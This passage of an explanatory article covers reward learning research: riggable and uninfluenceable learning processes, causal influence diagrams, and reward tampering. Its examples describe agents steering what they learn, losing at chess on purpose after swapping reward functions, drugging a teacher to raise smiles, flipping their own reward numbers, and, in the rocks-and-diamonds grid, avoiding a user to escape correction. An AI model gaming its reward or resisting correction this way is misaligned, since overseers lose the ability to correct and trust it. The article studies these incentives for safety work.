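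It isn't uninfluenceable, however. Armstrong and colleagues prove this by assuming that a suitable rule η exists and deriving a contradiction.

If the mother says "banker", the environments BB and BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_B. The probabilities that η gives to R_B in these two environments must therefore average 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, both must equal 1, so η gives R_B probability 1 in BD.

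If the father says "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, η assigns R_D to BD with certainty. η can't do both, so no such rule exists.

In BD, the child gets R_B by asking its mother and R_D by asking its father. In DB it is the other way round. The choice of parent matters in both environments, but the two effects are equally likely and cancel out. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guessed that unriggability and uninfluenceability match the distinction between average and individual effects in the study of cause and effect. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient. On Carey's reading, which fits the career example well, a process is unriggable if the agent's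 decision has no average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceable if the decision has no effect in any individual case.

An agent's effect on what it learns can defeat the purpose of learning even if that effect cancels out on average. Suppose the dinner service assigns equal probability to Alice asking for curry or pasta, and its learning process accepts either her request or the result of a coin toss. Tossing a coin leaves the expected reward function unchanged, so the process is unriggable. But if asking Alice takes even a little time, the service does better to toss the coin and learns nothing about what she wants.

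The career process becomes riggable if the child is certain that it lives in BD, where its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". The expected reward function is then R_B if the child asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer. An agent in this position may even accept a result that is worse according to every reward function it could end up with.

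### How easily the balance breaks

Armstrong's 2021 post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows that the process in the career example is unriggable exactly when BD and DB have the same probability, because then both parents are equally likely to say "banker". The process is uninfluenceable only when both probabilities are zero. In the earlier version, where the parents say "banker" with probabilities of 80% and 30%, BD must be 50 percentage points more likely than DB.

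Armstrong argues that an exact balance between BD and DB is an unusual coincidence, and that new information will usually upset it. For example, the child might find its mother's diary and become 90% sure that she would say "banker", while its beliefs about its father stay at 50%. Asking the mother is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, up from 5.5, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The child now has a reason to ask its mother that has nothing to do with which parent gives better advice.

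If the child could find the diary during the interaction, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition of unriggable requires the balance to hold after every partial history. A designer who leaves the diary out of the model will wrongly conclude that the process is unriggable.

If the parents always agree, the diary does no damage. When the child reads that the mother favours banking, it becomes equally confident that the father does, so it still has no reason to ask one rather than the other. Both answers have a common cause, and new information about that cause changes the child's expectations of both. Armstrong concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it remains unriggable when the agent gains extra information.

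Whether an agent can influence what it learns depends as much on its available actions as on its beliefs. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to a forum and earns reward when users type in the correct password. The learning process is uninfluenceable while the bot can only check passwords or ask users for them. It becomes riggable once the bot can send a slightly wider range of messages, including the password itself, even though the rule for deciding who is entitled to enter hasn't changed.

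Designers can't easily make a learning process unriggable or uninfluenceable and still be free to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Turning an unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one

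Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. Given any unriggable process ρ with prior ξ, there is another process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, such that

- ξ′ gives the same probability as ξ to every next observation, after any history and action
- ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward function for every complete history
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

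A policy's value depends on the learning process only through the expected reward function for each complete history. The two processes therefore give every policy the same value, so the same policies are optimal under both.

The new process in the theorem has the same expected reward function as the original, but it may give quite different probabilities to individual reward functions, and it may need environments that the designers consider impossible. So the theorem doesn't show that the original process was uninfluenceable.

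The proof constructs the new process step by step, using deterministic environments, each of which fixes in advance what the agent would observe after every sequence of actions. The new prior keeps the probability of each observation but treats the results of alternative actions as independent. For example, learning what the mother says gives the child no information about what the father would have said.

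The construction then gives each environment a reward function, starting with the expected reward function before the agent has acted. For every action the agent could take at any point, including those it won't take, it adds the change in the expected reward function that the action's result would cause. In an unriggable process, the possible changes from each action average to zero. Once the agent has acted, it knows the changes from the actions it took, and the unknown changes from the other actions average to zero. This leaves the original expected reward function.

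In the career example with four equally likely environments, the starting point is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent would change this to R_B, which adds ½R_B − ½R_D. Hearing "doctor" would add ½R_D − ½R_B. Adding both parents' changes to the starting point gives the following reward functions.

| Environment | Constructed reward function | Score it gives |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
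| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

To check this, suppose the child asks its mother and she says "banker". BB and BD are now equally likely, so the expected reward function is

½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

as it was in the original process. The scores agree too, since 14.5 and 5.5 average 10. If she says "doctor", the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1, the score under R_D.

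The two processes match in expectation, but they can leave the child with very different beliefs. In the original process, a child whose mother says "banker" is certain that it should pursue the banker function. In the constructed process, the same child is evenly divided between two other functions, one of which penalizes success as a doctor. Nobody in the story wants either of these functions. Armstrong and colleagues note that assigning 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and a reward of zero to the other two environments also works equally well.

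Armstrong's 2021 post gives a more natural equivalent. A ghost has an opinion about which career the child (a robot in the post) should follow. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. This version has only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the ordinary functions R_B and R_D fit them exactly. The child hears "banker" with the same probability as before, whichever parent it asks.

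The robot can't distinguish the ghost from two parents who agreed beforehand. So a child who can ask only one question can't tell whether its parents always agree or answer independently, since either way it has an even chance of hearing "banker" from whichever parent it asks. Yet its learning process is uninfluenceable only if the parents always agree, because then the other parent would have given the same answer.

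The child's choice of parent can determine its reward function even if it hears both answers. Armstrong and colleagues consider a version where the parents write their answers down, the child chooses whose answer to follow, and both answers are then revealed. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", the child knows that it is in BD. The learning process still gives it R_B if it chose its mother and R_D if it chose its father, so no single rule for BD fits both cases.

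The theorem still applies, but only if impossible environments are included. Armstrong and colleagues add twelve in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. With the original four, this makes sixteen equally likely environments. Suppose the child chooses its father and both notes say "banker". Four environments fit this result, and they differ in what the notes would have said if the child had chosen its mother. In two of them, her note would have said "banker", and the reward function is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D. In the other two, it would have said "doctor", and the reward function is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. The average is R_B, as required. The effects of the impossible environments cancel out in the agent's predictions, which are the same as they would be with only the original four.

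### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can exploit an unriggable process even when the expected reward function stays the same. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White, and its reward function gives 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays Black, and its reward function gives 0 if White wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

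The agent gets the White function on heads if it doesn't swap and on tails if it does. The probability is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has swapped is rewarded for losing, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 60% of its games when it tries to win, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.6 to almost 1.

The trick works because the expected reward depends on which reward function is paired with which side of the board. Swapping leaves the probability of each function at one half but pairs each one with the side where it is easier to satisfy. The test for unriggability averages over the coin toss, so it doesn't detect the change in pairing.

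Making the process uninfluenceable does not by itself solve the problem, because applying the theorem's construction to this game gives an uninfluenceable process under which swapping and losing is still optimal. This is an inference from the theorem and not a result in the paper.

If swapping has no effect on the coin, only two environments are possible. The coin lands heads whatever the agent does in one, and tails in the other. No rule for these two environments can reproduce the learning process, because heads leads to the White function if the agent doesn't swap and to the opposite function if it does. The construction adds two impossible environments, in which swapping changes how the coin lands, and makes all four equally likely.

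| Coin without a swap | Coin with a swap | Possible? | Constructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Yes | 0.5 whatever happens |
| Tails | Tails | Yes | 0.5 whatever happens |
| Heads | Tails | No | 1.5 if White wins, −0.5 otherwise |
| Tails | Heads | No | −0.5 if White wins, 1.5 otherwise |

If the agent swaps and the coin lands heads, the environments in the first and last rows fit what it has seen. Their rewards average 0 if White wins and 1 otherwise. The agent is playing White, so it should lose, as in the original process. The other three combinations of action and coin result also match it. Later moves don't affect the calculation, because the coin has already determined the reward function.

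In both environments that could occur, the constructed reward is 0.5 however the game ends. The agent cares about the result only because of environments in which its decision to swap would have changed the coin toss.

A simpler uninfluenceable process keeps only the two impossible environments, each with probability one half, and uses the ordinary reward functions. In effect, someone has decided in advance which colour ought to win, and the coin reveals which one. The agent will play that colour unless it swaps, in which case it will play the colour that ought to lose. Described this way, the agent sensibly serves a fixed goal by choosing the colour with which it can most easily bring about the right result. Its behaviour and all its predictions match those of the agent that manipulated its reward.

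Any policy that is optimal under some unriggable process is therefore also optimal under some uninfluenceable one, so requiring uninfluenceability doesn't rule out any more behaviour. Uninfluenceability adds a claim about where the reward function comes from, and this claim protects people only if the facts it refers to exist. Designers who want that protection should require the rule η to be defined on environments they believe are possible. The process with the child whose parents always agree meets this stricter requirement, but the chess process doesn't.

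### An agent that is certain smiles are the reward

AI safety researcher Koen Holtman raised a different objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose a reward function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every complete history. The agent's actions can't change the expected reward function, so the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because the rule η can assign the smile function to every environment. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

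Holtman concludes that the mathematical property doesn't provide what its name suggests, because the agent can still gain by manipulating the teacher's mind. He thinks this line of mathematics is most likely a dead end unless researchers add further constraints, although he would still like agents to have the property.

One reply is that both properties concern only the learning process. The agent in the smile example learns nothing, so it can manipulate the teacher without manipulating what it learns. Its designers gave it a bad reward function, and it would have the same incentive if they had written that function into its program.

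Armstrong defends this division of labour in his introduction by arguing that "how to learn" comes before "what to learn". In one example, an AI system is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could immediately ask a random guard and treat the answer as true. This is a proper learning process, even though the guard may be the liar. The answer "cake" means that either this guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or this guard lies and people prefer death. The system has learned a real fact about the world, but its designers linked that fact to the wrong reward function.

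A more careful system would first work out which guard tells the truth, and accept an answer only once it was sure. The answer would be more reliable, but the learning process can be riggable. If death is easier to provide than cake and the truthful guard is likely to say "cake", the system can gain by walking away before it is sure. A powerful system could also take control of the guard and force the answer "death". A system that asks a guard at random can't steer what it learns, but it may learn the opposite of what people want.

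Neither property supplies the assumptions that link what people do to what they want. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of what ordering a Sichuan hot pot reveals about someone's tastes. If these assumptions are wrong, an uninfluenceable process can still lead the agent to the wrong reward function.

The reply defends the definition against Holtman's example but concedes his practical point. People who worry that an agent will manipulate them usually care about being drugged as well as about the integrity of its learning process. An uninfluenceable dinner service has no reason to ask Alice leading questions to get an easier goal, but if its fixed goal rewards her cheerfulness, it may still have a reason to drug her food.

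Holtman also worried that if people's feedback can be influenced, an agent whose learning process assumes otherwise may hold strange beliefs about the world. He wrote that none of the toy examples he had tried to build made the matter clear to him. The constructed chess process is an example, since it requires an agent to treat it as possible that its own decision could change the result of a fair coin toss. In that case the strange beliefs do no extra harm, because they cancel out in every prediction the agent makes.

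For the further constraints, Holtman suggested models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He pointed to Everitt and Hutter's causal diagrams, which can be used to examine whether an agent has an incentive to affect a particular part of the world.

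## What goes wrong when the agent can steer its learning?

A learning process is riggable if the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy. An agent with such a process may give up reward to learn one function instead of another. Armstrong and colleagues show that it can even end up worse off according to every function it might have learned. They also trained agents in a small simulated grid, where one agent took a detour to ask a question whose answer was never in doubt, and another avoided asking at all.

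### Worse under every reward function

Suppose again that the child is certain its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". This time, the child loses one point if it asks its mother, whichever reward function it ends up with.

| Reward function | Score for asking the mother | Score for asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

If either reward function were fixed in advance, the child would ask its father, because that scores one point more under both functions. But the child's choice of parent also determines which function applies. It asks its mother because that gives it the banker function and a score of 9, while asking its father would give it the doctor function and a score of 1.

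Armstrong and colleagues say a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, from some point in the interaction onwards, another policy is guaranteed to earn more under every reward function the learning process could produce.

The child will sacrifice any amount below nine points to ask its mother. It can also prefer asking her when it isn't sure what either parent would say. With the earlier chances of hearing "banker", 80% from its mother and 30% from its father, asking her is worth 7.2 points after the one-point penalty, and asking him is worth 3.7.

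The definition is strict, because under each reward function the worst result of the better policy has to beat the best result of the chosen one. Suppose one visit to the father in a thousand ends in an accident that loses the child five points. Visiting him is then no longer guaranteed to be better, so the child's decision no longer counts as a certain sacrifice, although on average the child still loses almost as much by it as before.

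### When the agent avoids the sacrifice

By Proposition 6 in the paper, an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent's policy did make such a sacrifice, there would be another policy and, for each reward function, a threshold that the other policy's reward always exceeds and the agent's never reaches. These thresholds can be averaged for each policy, weighted by the probability that the agent ends up with each function under that policy. The other policy is worth more than its average, and the agent's policy is worth less than its own. If the choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of any function, the two averages are equal, so the other policy is worth more and the agent's policy wasn't optimal.

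For example, suppose the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, and asking the mother still loses the child a point. Thresholds of 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function average 5. Asking the mother is worth 4.5 and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the child asks the father.

The proof has a gap because an agent with an unriggable process may still be able to change the probabilities of individual reward functions. Suppose an agent chooses whether to stay or leave, then sees the result of a fair coin flip. Each of the four possible histories leads to a different reward function.

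| Reward function | Learned after | Stay, heads | Stay, tails | Leave, heads | Leave, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Stay, heads | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| R₂ | Stay, tails | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| R₃ | Leave, heads | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| R₄ | Leave, tails | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

If the agent stays, it learns R₁ or R₂, and if it leaves, it learns R₃ or R₄. The average of either pair gives 2 for staying and −1 for leaving, so the process is unriggable. Staying scores higher than leaving under all four functions, however the coin lands. But an agent that stays scores 0 under the function it learns, while an agent that leaves scores 1, so the optimal agent leaves.

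This counterexample is not in the paper. It depends on each of the four functions being a combination of the other three, with weights that add up to one. The proposition holds when none of the reward functions can be written this way, as with the banker and doctor functions. It also holds for every uninfluenceable process, because the agent then can't change the average probability of any function.

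Even where the proposition holds, it rules out only one kind of failure, sacrificing reward with certainty. The chess agent that swaps its reward function and then loses on purpose does not do this, because when it loses as White, it scores 1 under the function that rewards a win for Black.

### Why a small change in the rewards can matter

Theorem 7 concerns relabelling, in which the designers keep a learning process but replace each of its reward functions with another. Any history that led to the banker function now leads to its replacement with the same probability. The relabelling must be affine, meaning it preserves weighted averages. For instance, the replacement for an equal mixture of two functions must be an equal mixture of their replacements.

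According to the theorem, a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

Not every agent with a riggable process makes such a sacrifice. When there is no penalty for asking the mother, the child still asks her in order to get the banker function, but asking her isn't worse under either function, because each gives the same score whichever parent the child asks. Subtracting one point from every history in which the child asks its mother is an affine relabelling, and it produces the case in which the child accepts 9 instead of 10.

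Armstrong and colleagues also write that a riggable process means the agent is willing to sacrifice value for all possible reward functions. The theorem shows only that the agent would do so under some set of reward functions, which may not be the set it has. Designers still have reason to worry about a riggable process that causes no trouble in testing, because a one-point penalty is enough to produce the failure in the child's case.

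To prove that a suitable relabelling always exists, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point in the interaction where two actions lead to different expected reward functions. They then construct replacement functions whose scores depend only on which of these actions the agent takes, if either. In the career example, the replacements are as follows.

| Replacement for | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
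|---|---|---|
| Banker function | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor function | −1 | 0 |

If the agent asks the mother, it gets the banker replacement and scores 1. If it asks the father, it gets the doctor replacement and scores 0. So it asks the mother, even though asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother under either replacement.

The same construction works in longer interactions. Once the agent can no longer change the expected reward function, its choices don't affect its score. It can't gain by avoiding the two actions either, because every history without them scores 0.

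The paper's definition requires a relabelling to be one-to-one, but in this proof different functions can have the same replacement. Adding a very small multiple of each original function to its replacement fixes this without changing the argument.

For the other direction, an affine relabelling of an unriggable process is still unriggable because it preserves averages, so Proposition 6 rules out the sacrifice. This half of the theorem therefore needs the same restriction as the proposition.

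### The career example on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also tested what a standard learning algorithm would do with these processes. They turned the career example into a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money is one square north of the agent, and a stethoscope is one square south.

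Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

The first parent the agent visits tells it which reward function to adopt. Until then, the learning process gives each function a probability of one half, even when the parents' answers are certain.

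The agent's state consists of its position and its current belief about its reward function. There are twelve squares and three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided), which makes 36 states. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after each attempt. They tried a random action about a tenth of the time (an exploration rate of 0.1), and each episode lasted at most ten steps. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each setting and averaged the results.

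They compared this standard agent with one whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asks her. They stipulated that her answer is correct. In the table below, the nominal value is the expected reward according to the standard agent's learning process, and the true value is the expected reward according to the mother's answer. For the comparison agent, the two values are the same.

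| What the parents would say | Standard agent's route | Nominal value | True value | Comparison agent's route | Comparison agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Mother, then money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Mother, then follow her answer | 5.0 |
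| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Father, then follow his answer | 5.2 |

### Asking a question with a known answer

In the first setting, the mother is certain to say "banker". The comparison agent goes one step north and earns 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent goes two steps east to its mother, two steps back and one step north. It ends up in the same place after five steps, so it earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

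The agent gains no information from the detour, but the standard agent's learning process gives the banker function a probability of 1 only after the mother has said "banker". If the agent went straight to the money, it would still be undecided, and the nominal value would be only 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked its father first, it would adopt the doctor function and earn at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The detour is a sacrifice with certainty because it reduces the agent's reward under both functions, from 9.9 to 9.5 under the banker function and from −0.1 to −0.5 under the doctor function.

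### Refusing to ask

When both parents would say "doctor", the comparison agent goes one step south and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The standard agent goes north to the money without asking anyone, and its true reward is −0.1 because the doctor reward function gives nothing for money.

The forum post *probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* explains that if an agent is evenly divided between two reward functions and doesn't expect to learn more about them, maximising its expected reward is the same as maximising their average. An undecided agent therefore treats the money as worth 5, half its value under the banker function. The agent keeps this average and a nominal value of 4.9 if it doesn't ask, whereas asking its father, the nearer parent, would give it the doctor function and a value of 0.7.

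The designers chose the even split as a default, but changing it wouldn't make the agent ask. If the default gave the banker function a probability below 1/11, the agent would go straight to the stethoscope. Otherwise, it would go straight to the money. Either is worth more than the 0.7 it could get by asking. The sizes of the rewards matter more. If the stethoscope were worth more than 5.2 points, asking the father would have the higher value, so the agent would ask even though the answer would still be certain.

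Refusing to ask doesn't sacrifice reward with certainty, because going straight to the money is the best possible route under the banker function. It can still be more harmful than asking the needless question, which lost the agent 0.4 points but led it to the right career.

The agent learned to avoid visiting a parent through ordinary trial and error, which doesn't require it to understand its own learning process. During training, it received little reward in episodes where it visited a parent and more in episodes where it went straight to the money.

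### Asking the nearer parent

In the third setting, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Asking the father and returning to either object takes three steps, so the standard agent expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. Asking the mother takes two more steps and is worth 5.0, while not asking is worth 4.9, so the agent asks its father.

The parents agree half the time, and the agent then earns 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability. When they disagree, it goes to the wrong object and earns −0.3. Its true expected reward is

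¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45

The comparison agent makes the longer trip to the mother and earns 5.0. The standard agent therefore saves two steps, worth 0.2 points, but loses 2.55 points in true reward.

In the fourth setting, the parents always agree and the process is uninfluenceable. The comparison agent can learn what its mother would say by asking its father, so both agents take the shorter route and earn 5.2.

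### If the father were right

The true values depend on treating the mother's answer as correct, and nothing in the grid makes her a better judge than the father. The table below keeps both agents' routes but treats the father's answer as correct. Its values follow from the routes and do not appear in the paper.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | −0.5 | −0.1 |
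| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.25 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent that asks the needless question still loses 0.4 points by doing so, although both agents now end up in the wrong career. Refusing to ask is as harmful as before, because both parents would have said "doctor". In the third setting, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, whichever parent is right. But it now does better than the comparison agent, so whether asking him counts as a failure depends only on whose answer the designers consider correct.

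Anyone can calculate these values by hand, so the experiment's main contribution is to show that a common algorithm finds the bad policies without any instruction to manipulate its learning. It can't show how often similar failures would occur in larger systems, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing that on common benchmarks. The training also differs from the situation that motivates their paper, in which an agent learns and acts over a single continuous life. The agents in the grid had many episodes to learn what happens after asking each parent, and they started each episode undecided. An agent with only one life would have to predict the effect of asking before it had asked.

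## How can one tell whether an agent has an incentive to change its reward function?

In a small grid, one can train an agent or calculate the value of every route to find out whether the agent will steer its learning. Neither method is practical for a large system that nobody has built yet. Causal influence diagrams let designers rule out some incentives from the structure of a problem, without knowing probabilities or reward sizes.

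### Decisions, chances and rewards on one diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's actions. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent the rewards whose expected sum the agent maximises. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent everything else.

Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent direct effects, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it acts. For example, a hidden parameter θ has arrows to the rewards but no information link to any decision, because the agent can't see it.

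Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do once trained to maximise something. The paper also requires the arrows to represent causes, which ordinary influence diagrams do not.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a causal diagram, effects only travel in the direction of the arrows, so influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

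*Agent Incentives* applies this rule to a system that chooses posts to get clicks from a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks, so the user's later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward. The system might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no path leads from the posts to them, so changing them can't be an instrumental goal.

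*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presented an earlier version of the method, which required a path from the variable to the reward but not from the decision to the variable. Carey (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this overstates an agent's incentives, because it includes events the agent can't bring about.

Designers can remove an incentive by removing a path. For example, they could reward the posting system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions. If its training data came from users whose opinions had already shifted after reading earlier posts, the predictions would include the effect the designers wanted to exclude. *Agent Incentives* suggests training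 the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

A path may also run through the agent's own later decisions. If every path from X to a reward does so, X can help the agent only by informing those decisions. For example, a dinner service might have a reason to wipe its camera lens, but only to see Alice's plate more clearly.

### Why a path does not prove an incentive

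Suppose the posting system can choose a calm post or an angry one, and the angry post makes the user angry. The calm post gets 5 clicks. The angry post gets 8, but would get only 4 if the user were calm. The system chooses the angry post, and half of its clicks depend on the user's anger.

Now suppose the angry post would get 8 clicks from a calm user too. The system still chooses it and the user still gets angry, but the anger contributes nothing to the reward. The two cases differ only in their numbers and share the same diagram, with a path from the post through the user's mood to the clicks.

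The formal definition in *Agent Incentives* separates these cases. It imagines that the agent's decision stays the same but X takes the value X_d, which it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward. In the first case the two sides are 4 and 8, so there is an incentive on the user's mood. In the second, both sides are 8 and there is none.

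The paper proves that the path rule is the best possible rule based on the diagram alone. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to a reward, changing X doesn't change the reward. In both cases, the two sides are equal whatever the probabilities. Conversely, if a path leads from the decision through X to a reward, some choice of probabilities and rewards always produces an incentive. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but a path only shows that some system with this diagram has one, not that the system in question does.

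*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that judges each action by the current step's reward and approval score, leaving out later rewards. Its theorem, which uses the rule, states that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over current and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none over the later ones. The claim about MONA agents holds for every system with the MONA diagram, but the claim about ordinary agents, despite its wording, shows only that they can have such incentives.

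The diagrams have other limits. They don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and the modeller has to know which variables affect which. It is also hard to represent causal relationships that change over time. *Agent Incentives* proves its results for one agent making one decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one decision.

Later work addresses some of these limits. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games as a basis for extending incentive analysis to several agents and decisions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) also uses diagrams with several agents, and introduces a version for uncertain causal structure. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from a causal graph. The algorithm adds a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and draws arrows to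 that node from the variable and its direct effects. A variable that matters only as a means gets no value node. The modeller still has to supply the causal graph and decide what has value.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function within reach

The diagram for an agent with a modifiable reward function contains two kinds of path from its first action to a later reward. One runs through the state of the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. The other runs through the implemented reward function, so the path rule can't exclude tampering.

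To find out whether the agent would really tamper, we need a specific case. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid from Everitt and colleagues, the reward at each step is

(diamond number × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock number × rocks in the goal area)

The program starts with the diamond number at −1 and the rock number at +1, the reverse of what the designers want. The agent can visit the user to have both corrected, or it can flip either one itself.

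The rock number is already +1, so a standard agent only needs to flip the diamond number to +1 and stay away from the user. It then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, while the intended reward is 0.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to score its whole plan with the reward function it has when it makes the plan. The idea dates back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, which are agents that can rewrite any part of their own program. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future steps t, where θₜ is the reward parameter in force at step t. An agent with the remedy, planning at step k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ) instead, where θₖ is the current parameter. It can't tamper with θₖ, because θₖ was set before it acts.

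Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. An agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond number, since its current function will still count every diamond as −1.

But if the program changes in the meantime, the agent will use a different function to make its later plans. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This self-contradictory behaviour is called time-inconsistency. How the agent responds to the user depends on whether it takes time-inconsistency into account.

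A TI-considering agent predicts how its reward function will change and what it will do as a result. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under each reward function it might have by then and using those answers to plan the step before. Its later self is in effect another agent, possibly with different goals, and the current agent can influence it by controlling which reward function it gets. The path of influence runs from the first action to the later reward function, then to the later action, the state of the world and finally the reward as judged by the first function.

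In the grid, the TI-considering agent foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user, changes neither number and collects rocks. This fits Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent will want to preserve its reward function so that its future actions serve its present goals.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions. This assumption is false if the function changes, but it means the agent has no reason to resist a correction. In the diagram of the agent's objective, no path leads from the later reward function to the rewards the agent is maximising. In the grid, this agent doesn't avoid the user or make a special effort to change the numbers, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

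The table shows the reward per step if each agent brings in one of each object it wants. The amounts follow from the reward formula.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both numbers +1 | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and keeps the wrong numbers | Rock | 1 | −1 |
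| TI-ignoring | Accepts the user's correction | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

In the two-year career example, after a year in banking, the child can ask either its mother, who will confirm its goal of being a banker, or its father, who will correct it.

| Child | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| TI-considering | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
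| TI-ignoring | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The TI-considering child has even more reason than the standard child to avoid its father. The standard child would at least get one point for working in a hospital, but the TI-considering child judges that work by the banker function, which gives no points for it. Judging plans by the current reward function removes the incentive to adopt an easier goal, but it can strengthen the incentive to resist correction.

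The TI-ignoring child expects to work in banking next year whichever parent it asks, so it has no reason to avoid its father or seek him out. Similarly, the agent in the grid has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, and gets corrected because the user stands between it and the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, a TI-ignoring agent would collect rocks and never be corrected.

Designers who use a TI-ignoring agent therefore have to make sure corrections reach it. They also have to protect its reward function from accidents, because the agent won't. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function or for the user to be able to change it. An agent that learns a hidden intended reward can plan for a correction without resisting it, but it relies on other assumptions.

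### What the diagrams leave out on purpose

These conclusions depend on three assumptions, each of which excludes certain arrows from the diagram.

| Assumption | What it rules out | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private | The reward function directly affecting the world | The agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate |
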